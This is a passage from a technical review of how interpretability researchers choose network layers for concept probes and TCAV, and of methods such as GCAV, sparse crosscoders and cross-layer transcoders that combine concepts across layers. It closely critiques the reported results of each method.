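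A rule for choosing the layer has to be based on more than how much information each layer contains about the photograph. Later layers cannot add to that information, so none would score higher than the pixels by that measure.

Regularity presumably means that a simple rule connects the activations with the concept. Suppose each layer produces one number per image. At an early layer, striped images have the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and plain ones have 2, 4, 6 and 8. At a later layer, striped images have the values 1 to 4, and plain ones have 5 to 8. Either layer's value determines the label exactly, but separating striped from plain images takes seven thresholds at the early layer and only one at the later layer. A probe trained on few examples will find the single threshold much more easily.

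The obvious alternative is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the highest held-out accuracy. This takes longer and exaggerates the best layer's accuracy. With 100 test images and a true accuracy of 80% at each of 20 layers, the best of the 20 results would average about 87% if the errors were independent. The exaggeration is smaller when all layers use the same test images, because the errors are then partly shared. To test an automatic rule fairly, its layer should therefore be compared, on images kept out of the search, with the layer the full search selected. Otherwise the comparison will overstate how far the rule falls short of the search.

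No single layer is best for every concept. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) compares probes for snakes with probes for "high-low frequency", a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one. Accuracy rose steadily with depth for snakes, but for high-low frequency it was highest at intermediate layers and comparatively low at both ends of the network. One explanation in the paper is that the snake images came from ImageNet classes, which the networks had learned to recognise at their output.

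This also makes it hard to validate a selection rule. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (2023) tests several measures of how well a layer represents a concept. A self-organising map arranges activations on a grid so that similar ones land on nearby cells, and the measures compare the cells that a concept's examples activate with those that examples in general activate. The paper judges the measures by assuming that a network represents its target classes better at layers closer to the output. That is reasonable for classes, but a measure that always gave later layers higher scores would pass the test and still lead to the wrong layer for high-low frequency.

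A probe's high accuracy may also have little to do with the network. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) measured how well a linear model predicts labelled concepts directly from the pixels. Accuracy was 84% for a dataset of traffic signs, but only 52% for a synthetic dataset called XTRAINS. A probe that reached 85% at some layer would therefore be a clear success for XTRAINS, but barely better than using the pixels for the traffic signs. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* uses another baseline, networks with random weights, to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture or the probe.

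One of the five probe types in *On the Performance of Concept Probing* doesn't require choosing a single layer. It searches a set of layers for a group of units, possibly spanning several layers, from which it can read the concept. This is convenient for recognising a concept, but it is unclear how to compute a TCAV score for such a group. A small change to units in an early layer also changes units in later layers, so changing them all at once would count part of the effect twice.

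### Rules that do not look for the highest accuracy

In networks with skip connections, a layer can have high accuracy just because it carries forward what an earlier layer computed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* therefore looks for the layer at which the average probe score of examples with the concept rises most steeply. The paper calls this the belief layer. Its accuracy must also be within 2–8% of the highest.

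Suppose the average score is 0.50, 0.55, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.91 at five successive layers, and the accuracy is 60%, 70%, 94%, 95% and 96%. The fifth layer is the most accurate, but the belief layer is the third, where the score rises by 0.30. An analyst who wants to know where the network forms the concept would choose the third, while one who only wants to detect it would choose the fifth.

Henry chooses the layer where a concept's direction settles, and criticises the common practice of probing the last layer or trying several and reporting the best. *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, Henry's blog post about this work, reports that in 34 models the separation between examples with and without a concept often peaks at more than one layer. If so, any rule that picks one layer will miss part of what the network does with the concept. These findings still need independent replication.

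Nolting and colleagues chose layer 9 of their animal recognition network because steps along the concept directions there had the best trade-off between a strong effect on the output and little damage to the network's performance. This rule would exclude a layer where the concept is easy to read but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The choice still depends on how the analyst finds the direction. Two standard linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, gave almost the same accuracy at every layer. The difference between the average activations of the two groups did much worse, with an AUROC for sex that peaked at 0.77.

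### Why discovered concepts need a different rule

A rule like that of de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues chooses a layer for a given concept. Automatic discovery needs a layer to search, so someone must choose one before there are any discovered concepts to give the rule.

An analyst could run discovery at one layer, treat membership of each cluster as a label, and then apply the rule to all layers. But this would give an unfair advantage to the layer that determined the clusters. People could remove this advantage by deciding what each cluster shows and labelling new images accordingly, but discovery was supposed to save them this work.

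One could choose a layer without labels by measuring how stable its clusters are. This would involve splitting the photographs of a class in half, running discovery on each half at the same layer, and using both sets of clusters to sort segments from a third group of photographs. At a good layer, the two sets should group the same segments together more often than expected by chance. However, a layer could also do well on this test by consistently separating bright segments from dark ones.

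Measuring a direction's effect on the output also requires no concept labels, so the rule of Nolting and colleagues could be adapted. An analyst would take small steps along each discovered direction and compare the change in class scores with the change caused by equally long steps in random directions. The step size would need a common scale across layers, such as a fixed percentage of each layer's average activation length.

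None of these rules settles how to judge a whole set of concepts. One layer might yield ten stable colour concepts, while another yields three less stable concepts that show parts of a van. The first layer would be more useful for checking whether a classifier relies on paint colour, and the second for finding out which parts it recognises. The analyst would therefore need to specify which kind of concept they are looking for before a rule could choose the layer automatically.

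### How GCAV merges the vectors

The Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV) method is meant to remove the need to choose a layer. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested it in *GCAV* on GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, three convolutional ImageNet classifiers. For each labelled concept, they used 50 images to train ten CAVs at each of nine or ten layers, with a different set of 50 random images for each of the ten. Three training stages then combine the CAVs from all layers into one vector.

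The CAVs have different numbers of dimensions at different layers, so the first stage trains an autoencoder for each layer. The encoder compresses each CAV to a size that is the same for all layers of a network (4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2, and 2,048 for ResNet50V2). The decoder turns these numbers back into a vector of the original size. The training loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the original CAV and the reconstruction. This loss ignores the vector's length, which doesn't affect the TCAV score.

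Equal length does not make the vectors comparable, since each autoencoder can arrange its numbers differently. The second stage therefore trains a small network to bring the vectors of one concept from different layers together. It does so by contrastive learning, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_a, z_p)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z_a, z_p)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\text{sim}(z_a, z_n)/\tau}}.$$

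Here $z_a$ and $z_p$ come from the same concept at two layers, each $z_n$ comes from a CAV that separates one set of random images from another, sim is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. With $\tau = 0.5$ and two random vectors each at a similarity of 0.2, raising the similarity of the matching pair from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.74 to 0.47. A second term, with three times the weight, penalises the network for changing each vector too much.

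This loss contrasts concept vectors only with random CAVs, so it does not penalize identical vectors for "striped" and "zigzagged" as long as both differ from the random ones.

In the third stage, a self-attention module reweights the vectors from the different layers and averages them into one GCAV. The decoders from the first stage then translate the GCAV back into a vector for each layer. He and colleagues compute an ordinary TCAV score with each of these vectors and call the result a TGCAV score.

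The loss for the fusion stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{var}} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Var}\left(s_1^{(i)}, \dots, s_L^{(i)}\right) + \lambda_{\text{cons}} \cdot \left(1 - \cos(\tilde v_l, r_l)\right),$$

where $s_1^{(i)}$ to $s_L^{(i)}$ are the scores of example *i* at the *L* layers, $\tilde v_l$ is the merged vector after decoding for layer *l*, and $r_l$ is a reference vector for the same layer. The first term penalises scores that differ between layers, and the second penalises decoded vectors that point away from the reference. He and colleagues give the first term three times the weight of the second. Because a count of positive derivatives has no useful gradient, they replace the yes-or-no threshold during training with a smooth curve that gradually becomes steeper.

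### Results on three networks

He and colleagues tested nine pairings of a class with a texture concept on each network. The standard deviation across layers fell in all 27 cases. The table shows some of them.

| Network | Class and concept | Mean score, separate CAVs | Mean score, merged | Standard deviation, separate CAVs | Standard deviation, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Zebra, dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
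| GoogLeNet | Zebra, striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | Zebra, zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| ResNet50V2 | Zebra, striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2 | Zebra, zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50V2 | Spider web, cobwebbed | 0.644 | 0.784 | 0.127 | 0.083 |
| MobileNetV2 | Zebra, striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | Zebra, zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |

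The mean scores changed by 0.05 on average across the 27 cases, with the largest changes for "zigzagged" in GoogLeNet and "cobwebbed" in ResNet50V2. In GoogLeNet, "striped" still scored about 0.32 higher than "dotted" for zebras, so the merged vectors still distinguish these concepts.

He and colleagues also claim that merging suppresses irrelevant concepts, and name "zigzagged" as one that scores too high for zebras. After merging, its mean score fell in GoogLeNet but rose slightly in the other two networks, ending level with "striped" in ResNet50V2 and above it in MobileNetV2.

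They also report the range ratio, another measure of variation, which they define as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the highest. TCAV scores are never negative, so this ratio cannot exceed 1, but the main results include values up to 1.576, for "dotted" in GoogLeNet. Dividing by the mean instead would make this value possible, with the scores spanning a range of 0.73. The standard deviations are the safer measure.

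### Whether more stable scores are more accurate

The main objection to these results is that the fusion loss penalises variance across layers, so a fall in variance shows that the training worked, but not that the new scores are closer to the truth. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 at three layers have a variance of 0.06. Changing all three to 0.6 would reduce the variance to zero, but so would changing them all to 0.1.

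The paper's supplementary experiments support this objection. The next table shows the "striped" scores for zebras in GoogLeNet for different weights in the fusion loss.

| Weight of variance term to consistency term | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate CAVs, no merging | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| 3 to 1 (used in the main results) | 0.699 | 0.042 |

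With equal weights, the merged scores vary almost as much as the separate ones. Only the heavier penalty makes them stable, and it also lowers the mean from 0.84 to 0.70. Changing the weights in the alignment stage lowered the mean to as little as 0.51. GCAV therefore replaces the choice of layer with a choice of weights, which can affect the score about as much.

Without the fusion stage, the only one that penalises variance, the standard deviations are 0.220 for "striped", 0.297 for "dotted" and 0.281 for "zigzagged", all higher than with separate CAVs. Compression and alignment alone therefore don't make the scores agree.

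He and colleagues use the consistency term to address the worry about meaning. When they removed it from both stages, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer. This shows that the term matters, but also that scores can agree across layers after the vectors have lost their meaning.

The protection this term gives depends on how far a vector can turn from its reference before the total loss rises. The separate scores for "dotted" in GoogLeNet have a standard deviation of 0.218, or a variance of 0.048. Eliminating this variance would lower the weighted loss by 0.14. The total loss would therefore still fall even if this required turning the vectors away from their references, provided they turned less than about 31 degrees (a cosine above 0.86).

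A turn of that size can change the sign of a derivative. If a CAV is (1, 0) and an image's gradient is (−0.05, 0.30), the directional derivative is −0.05. Turning the CAV by 31 degrees to (0.86, 0.51) changes the derivative to 0.11. If most images of the class have similar gradients, the TCAV score can go from nearly 0 to nearly 1 while the vector stays close to its reference. He and colleagues don't report the cosines their merged vectors reached.

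It is also unclear which vector is the reference. In the main text, it is the layer's aligned vector after decoding, which the second stage has already moved towards the other layers. But the appendix describes a comparison with the original CAV, which would be a stronger safeguard.

### Localisation maps and attacks

He and colleagues also mapped where each concept appears in an image, combining the maps from all layers of GoogLeNet for a spider's web, a honeycomb and the stripes on a zebra. With a separate concept activation vector (CAV) for each layer, the combined map for "striped" included parts of the sky and surroundings, while the map from the merged vectors was concentrated on the zebra's body.

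This is some evidence that merging did not destroy the meaning of these three concepts. But the comparison uses a few pictures, without a measurement such as the share of each map that lies on the zebra. A vector that had drifted from stripes towards zebras in general would also highlight the body. And a map can correctly show where a concept appears even if the score for the concept's effect on the class is wrong.

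In another experiment, He and colleagues altered the example images for "dotted" so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer, mixed5a, moved towards those of "striped". The score for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with separate CAVs and from 0.38 to 0.49 with merged ones. He and colleagues attribute the smaller rise with merged CAVs to using several layers, which limits the damage an attack on one of them can do.

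The attack affected more than one layer, however. A rise of 0.44 at only one of the nine layers would have raised the mean by 0.05, but the mean of the separate scores rose by 0.29, from 0.46 to 0.75, and the mean of the merged scores rose by 0.16. The merged scores were more resistant to the attack in this one case, but a method that brings scores closer together might also be less sensitive to real differences between networks.

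A more direct test would pass CAVs made from random images through the whole procedure. If their scores became as stable as those of "dotted", stability would not be evidence that a concept is meaningful. Another test would compute Nicolson and colleagues' consistency error for the merged vectors at pairs of layers. If merging finds a direction with the same meaning throughout the network, this error should be lower than for separate CAVs, though it generally cannot reach zero because the layer-consistency theorem rules out exact agreement across most nonlinear layers. Their Elements images would also show whether merging resolves contradictions correctly. For "cross" and "solid red squares", the concept's influence appears positive at one layer and negative at the next, and merging could just as easily make both layers wrong as make both right.

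### Matching clusters before merging them

GCAV requires vectors for the same concept to be matched across layers. The analyst knows which CAVs represent "striped" because they all come from the same 50 images. If discovery runs separately at each layer, it might return 25 clusters at one layer and 25 at the next, with no indication of which ones correspond.

The analyst could match clusters across layers by comparing their members. Suppose a wheel cluster at an early layer has 40 segments, and at a later layer 24 of them fall in one cluster of 40 and the other 16 in a second cluster of 40. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared members by the number that belong to at least one of the two clusters being compared. It is 24/56, or 0.43, for the first match and 16/64, or 0.25, for the second. Both overlaps are far above chance, since two random sets of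 40 out of 7,250 segments would share 0.2 segments on average. The analyst then has to decide whether the wheel concept has one successor or two.

Settings that seem unimportant at one layer can distort the matching of concepts between layers. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, so two clusters from different layers with the same 300 members could keep different ones and seem unrelated. Matching the clusters before trimming them would be better. In a Visual Concept Connectome, the segments differ between layers, so the analyst would have to compare the areas they cover or how strongly each concept responds to whole images.

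Some concepts at one layer have no counterpart at another. If one layer has separate concepts for roofs and sky, and a later layer combines them into a roof against the sky, a one-to-one match has to leave out either the roof or the sky. An algorithm that forced a match for the leftover concept would give GCAV two different concepts as if they were the same. The alignment stage would pull their vectors together and the fusion stage would make their scores agree, so the mistake would be hard to notice.

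GCAV could instead merge CAVs trained at every layer on the segments of one fixed cluster. This would require no matching, but the analyst would still have to choose the layer for concept discovery.

### Reporting several layers separately

The alternative to merging is to create CAVs for several layers, as Nicolson and colleagues advise, and to treat disagreement between the layers as information about the network.

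Merging concept vectors can hide disagreement between layers, as the results for "dotted" in GoogLeNet show. The separate scores average 0.463 with a standard deviation of 0.218, so the layers disagree considerably. The merged scores, at 0.373 with a standard deviation of 0.019, look like a settled finding that dots make the network less likely to predict "zebra". The separate scores also show that all three concepts tested for zebras scored high at one layer, mixed4e. He and colleagues take this as a sign of unreliability, but the CAVs there may have picked up something that pictures of textures share and ordinary photographs lack. Training each CAV against images of the other textures would test this.

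Whether merging makes sense depends partly on why the layers disagree. If they measure different components of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, a single score hides the difference. If the disagreement is mostly noise, combining the layers is reasonable, but averaging the separate scores does that without any training. The average typically differs from the merged mean by only 0.05, and the analyst can report the standard deviation next to it.

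Reporting layers separately has its own weakness, because someone with nine scores can emphasise the one that fits their expectations. Choosing the layers before computing any scores would limit this, as would publishing each layer's score with its null score and CAV accuracy. GCAV users can publish the same figures with little extra work, because the method trains CAVs at every layer before merging them.

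## Learning one dictionary of concepts from several layers

GCAV merges concept vectors only after someone has found them at each layer and decided which ones belong together. Other methods learn one set of concepts from several layers at once, which removes the need to match clusters afterwards. Most of these methods extend the sparse autoencoder, and most of the evidence comes from language models.

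### A sparse autoencoder at one layer

A sparse autoencoder computes a long list of concept strengths, $f$, from an activation $a$ and then reconstructs the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one discovered concept. These directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more concepts than the activation has numbers. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction while keeping most strengths at zero, either by penalising large strengths or by keeping only the *k* largest. An autoencoder for activations of 512 numbers might have 32,768 concepts, of which 32 are active at a time. Unlike NMF, an autoencoder can handle negative activations, which are common in transformers.

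*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the usual procedure for images, which is to train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a vision transformer, using randomly sampled image patches. An analyst can then select a patch and look up other images that activate the same concepts.

Training an autoencoder at each of several layers, as in *VisualScratchpad*, covers more of the network but produces separate lists of concepts with many duplicates. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical network in which two concepts persist through five layers and combine into a third, present at the last three of them. Separate autoencoders would return 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 concepts where three would be enough.

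### The sparse crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues' solution, the sparse crosscoder, computes a single list of strengths from all the chosen layers. With $a^l(x)$ as the activation of input *x* at layer *l*, the strengths are

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l\, a^l(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

The crosscoder then reconstructs each layer from the same strengths, using separate directions for each layer:

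$$\hat a^l(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^l\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^l.$$

The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty, whose weight is $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \left\| a^l(x) - \hat a^l(x) \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \left\| W_{\text{dec},i}^l \right\|.$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^l$ is the direction of concept *i* at layer *l*, and its length is called the decoder norm. Suppose a concept for stripes has decoder norms of 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 at four layers. For an image in which its strength is 2, it adds vectors of length 0, 1.8, 1.6 and 0.2 to the four reconstructions. The crosscoder therefore represents stripes mainly at the second and third layers, hardly at the fourth and not at all at the first. (The first layer could still contain information about stripes that the crosscoder assigns to other concepts.)

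This reading is valid only if the activations have similar lengths at all layers. If the activations at the fourth layer were 20 times longer, the same concept would have a decoder norm of 2.0 there, and the fourth layer would look like the most important. Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations before training to avoid this.

The form of the penalty also affects the norms. The penalty for the stripes concept is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8 per unit of strength, and the small norm at the fourth layer contributes 0.1 of that. If the penalty used the length of all four directions joined into one vector, the total would be 1.21, and the fourth layer would add only 0.004. Training would then do little to remove small norms, and more concepts would seem to extend over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of the norms in their experiments.

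The norms do not show whether the concept keeps the same direction across layers. Its directions at the second and third layers could be at right angles, because a crosscoder treats a concept as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs.

### How crosscoders compare with separate autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of concepts, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. At large compute budgets, however, it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. The crosscoder also needed far fewer active concepts to describe the whole model at a given error, since a concept active at ten layers counts once for a crosscoder but ten times for separate autoencoders.

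The decoder norm of most concepts peaked at one layer and fell off on either side, often gradually. The concepts' directions were more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance but still changed substantially, even where the norms stayed large. Lindsey and colleagues had the informal impression that the concepts were about as interpretable as those from ordinary autoencoders, and they present the whole study as preliminary.

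### The multi-layer sparse autoencoder

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead train one ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activations from every layer of a transformer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. A token in a 12-layer model therefore provides 12 examples, each with its own list of concept strengths. All layers must have the same number of dimensions, and a concept counts as the same across layers only if its direction stays roughly the same. Skip connections make a stable direction more plausible but do not guarantee it.

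To measure how widely a concept is spread over the layers, Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance of the layer number, weighted by the concept's strength at each layer. If a concept is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, with the same strength, the variance is zero for each token but 9 for the two together.

The results for real language models resembled this example. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for a single concept was 54–88% of the variance for all concepts. For a single concept on a single token, the average variance was only about 1–10% of the concept's overall variance. A single concept was therefore often active at several layers across the dataset, but mostly at one layer for any given token.

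A crosscoder cannot show such differences between inputs because its decoder norms are the same for every input. The stripes concept always contributes to the second and third layers in a ratio of 9 to 8, even if stripes appear clearly at the second layer for some photographs and at the third for others. Lawson and colleagues first tried a single list of concept strengths shared by all layers, but abandoned it partly because they could not use it to follow a concept's activity across layers.

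If a concept's direction changes between layers, the multi-layer autoencoder might use a different dictionary entry for it at the next layer, which would hide that the concept continues. Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates by measuring the cosine similarity between concept directions. They found few similar pairs compared with an artificial dictionary of noisy copies, whose similarities peaked around 0.5. Near-copies are therefore unlikely to be common, but the test would miss duplicates whose directions differ more, and the crosscoder results suggest that such larger changes occur.

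They also tried to correct for changes in direction by translating each layer's activations into a form closer to the last layer's before encoding them. They expected this to make concepts active at more layers, but the variance for a single concept over the whole dataset fell to 37–41% of the total.

In three small Pythia models, the multi-layer autoencoder reconstructed each layer about as well as an autoencoder trained on that layer alone. It left 8–11% of the variance unexplained in those models, but 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

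### Which layers a crosscoder reads from

Decoder norms show where a concept helps to reconstruct the activations, but the crosscoder may detect it somewhere else. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured this by setting one layer's input to zero at a time and recording the average relative change in a concept's strength, $S_l$. The concept's functional coherence is

$$c = \frac{\sum_l S_l}{\max_l S_l}.$$

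Functional coherence ranges from 1, if the concept's strength depends on only one layer, to the number of layers, if it depends equally on all of them. Replacing $S_l$ with the decoder norms gives the norm coherence, which is 1.8/0.9 = 2 for the stripes concept. If removing each of the four layers in turn changed the concept's strength by 0%, 80%, 10% and 10%, its functional coherence would be only 1.25. The crosscoder would be detecting stripes mostly at the second layer and inferring the third layer's activations from that.

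In crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of language models, average norm coherence was above 7, but average functional coherence was only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find concepts that span several layers.

This conclusion may be too strong, because neighbouring layers often carry similar information. Suppose two layers both contain the value 1 whenever stripes are present. A crosscoder could read only the first layer, read only the second, or average the two, and it would get the same strength each time. The functional coherence would be 1 in the first two cases and 2 in the third, although the network is the same. A low value therefore doesn't prove that a concept exists at only one or two layers.

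Demou and colleagues modified the crosscoder by making the weights for different layers share common factors, so that a concept's directions in different layers are no longer independent. During training, they also hid each layer's input with a probability of 5%, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, but sharing factors alone did not raise it.

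The next table compares the methods on reconstruction and on how well their concepts identify categories of text, such as news topics. The F1 score, shown here from 0 to 100, combines the share of a category's texts that a concept detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Model | Error: separate autoencoders | Error: standard crosscoder | Error: shared factors | F1: separate autoencoders | F1: standard crosscoder | F1: shared factors | F1: shared factors and hidden layers |
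|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Demou and colleagues found that the standard crosscoder had the largest reconstruction error for every model, which seems to contradict Lindsey and colleagues. The results may differ partly because the studies matched the methods differently. Lindsey and colleagues compared dictionaries with the same total number of concepts. Demou and colleagues allowed a crosscoder an average of 64 active concepts per token, shared across all eight layers. Eight separate autoencoders with the same setting would have 512 in total.

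The version without hidden layers had the best F1 scores, but its functional coherence was no higher than the standard crosscoder's, so its better scores can't come from spreading concepts over more layers. The results come from only one training run per model and variant.

Demou and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each concept had a meaning or only reflected surface patterns such as digits. With both changes, the number of meaningful concepts rose from 160 to 2,045 for GPT2-Small and from 405 to 3,319 for Gemma2-2B, out of 16,384. This comparison does not include separate autoencoders. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini does not always reliably distinguish meaningful concepts from surface patterns.

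### Whether another training run finds the same concepts

A concept that appears in one training run may be missing from the next, even if the data and layers are the same. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B. In one test, both inputs were the same activations from layer 12, so differences between layers could not affect the outcome. Runs with different random seeds still shared only 2.7% of their 50 top-ranked concepts.

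The instability came largely from the direction along which the activations vary most. When this direction bypassed the crosscoder, which then reconstructed only the rest of the activations, the share of common concepts rose to 91.3%. When a random direction bypassed it instead, the share was 3.3%. An analyst should therefore train a crosscoder more than once before interpreting a concept's decoder norms as a property of the network.

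### Choosing a layer for each input

Another method, RouteSAE, selects one layer for each input instead of reconstructing several layers jointly. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) add up the activations from several layers and give the sum to a small router, which assigns a probability to each layer. A sparse autoencoder shared by all the layers then encodes the activation from the most probable layer.

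RouteSAE was tested on the middle half of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's layers and compared with an ordinary autoencoder at layer 11, about three quarters of the way through the model. With 64 active concepts, RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable concepts, and they scored 22.3% higher for interpretability. But a version that weighted all layers equally, without a learned router, sometimes found even more concepts. The increase in number may therefore come more from using several layers than from choosing the right one. The comparison also doesn't show whether a different single layer would have done better than layer 11.

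Shi and colleagues found only about 200 interpretable concepts with a crosscoder, compared with over 3,000 with the ordinary autoencoder. They had to implement the crosscoder themselves, and they suspect that their threshold for counting a concept was too high for it, so the gap is weak evidence against crosscoders.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, object that a shared autoencoder may miss abstractions specific to one layer. They keep a separate dictionary for each layer and train its active concepts to predict those of the next layer, working backwards from the output. In eight language models, concepts at neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with other methods, including crosscoders. As with GCAV, the training directly rewards some of this agreement, so they treat experiments that change or remove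 concepts as their main independent evidence.

### Image models

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied a relative of the crosscoder to CLIP's image transformers. A transcoder uses sparse concept strengths to predict the output of a layer's MLP block, the part that processes each token separately. An ordinary transcoder uses concepts from the same layer, while a cross-layer transcoder also uses concepts from earlier layers:

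$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \leq j} W^{i \to j} z_i,$$

where $z_i$ contains the strengths at layer *i* and $W^{i \to j}$ the directions in which those concepts contribute to layer *j*.

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the predictions by inserting them into the network in place of the real MLP outputs. The table shows the accuracy of a 12-layer model on 100 ImageNet classes. The model scored 80.42% with its real MLP outputs.

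| Outputs replaced | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token, all layers | 80.46% | 80.86% |
| All tokens, last five layers | 80.02% | 80.44% |
| All tokens, all layers | 70.10% | 68.90% |

Cross-layer transcoders preserve the network's accuracy about as well as separate ones. Their advantage is that they split each prediction into contributions from different layers. For image patches, most of the prediction came from the layer itself, while for the CLS token, which summarizes the whole image, it came from many earlier layers. Joint training may therefore be less useful for studying the concepts in image regions than for studying the whole-image summary.

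Chatzoudis and colleagues checked these contributions at the last layer. On the ImageNet classes, removing the highest-scoring source layer lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the four highest-scoring layers gave 80.56%. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the top four layers lowered accuracy from 61.31% to 59.96%, almost as much as removing the top layer, which lowered it to 59.68%. Four layers were enough to preserve accuracy on the ImageNet classes, but not quite on CIFAR-100. The tests remove all of a layer's concepts together, so they do not measure the importance of any single concept.

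Convolutional networks pose an additional problem for joint methods because their grids shrink with depth. In ResNet-50, one position at the end of the last stage covers the same area as 64 positions at the end of the first. The analyst would have to average the early positions or copy the late one, and averaging could erase concepts that cover only a small area. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) applies a crosscoder to InceptionV1, a convolutional network, but only at one layer. The crosscoder learns concepts from that layer's activations for rotated and reflected copies of an image.

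### What the analyst still has to choose

Joint methods still require choosing which layers to include. Lindsey and colleagues used every layer, while Demou and colleagues used eight from the middle of the network. There may be no natural number of layers to include. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted each concept to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed fairly steadily with the width of the window, with no obvious best width.

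The analyst also decides how much each layer's reconstruction error counts. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same relative error adds 100 times as much to the squared error, so the dictionary will mostly describe that layer. Rescaling the activations gives the layers similar weight, but someone looking for object parts may not want an early layer that mainly represents edges to count as much as a late one.

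The number of active concepts can also differ between layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that a cross-layer transcoder that learned how to divide its active concepts among layers gave a larger share to the intermediate ones. It explained more variance than all the methods it was compared with, even with 20% fewer active concepts than one of them.

None of these choices determines how a concept affects the output. A crosscoder's concept has one strength but a separate direction at each layer, and an analyst can calculate the directional derivative along each one. These derivatives can contradict each other, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not require the directions to have the same effect. Nicolson and colleagues' consistency error could measure how closely a step along the stripes direction at the second layer matches a step along the stripes direction at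 the third.
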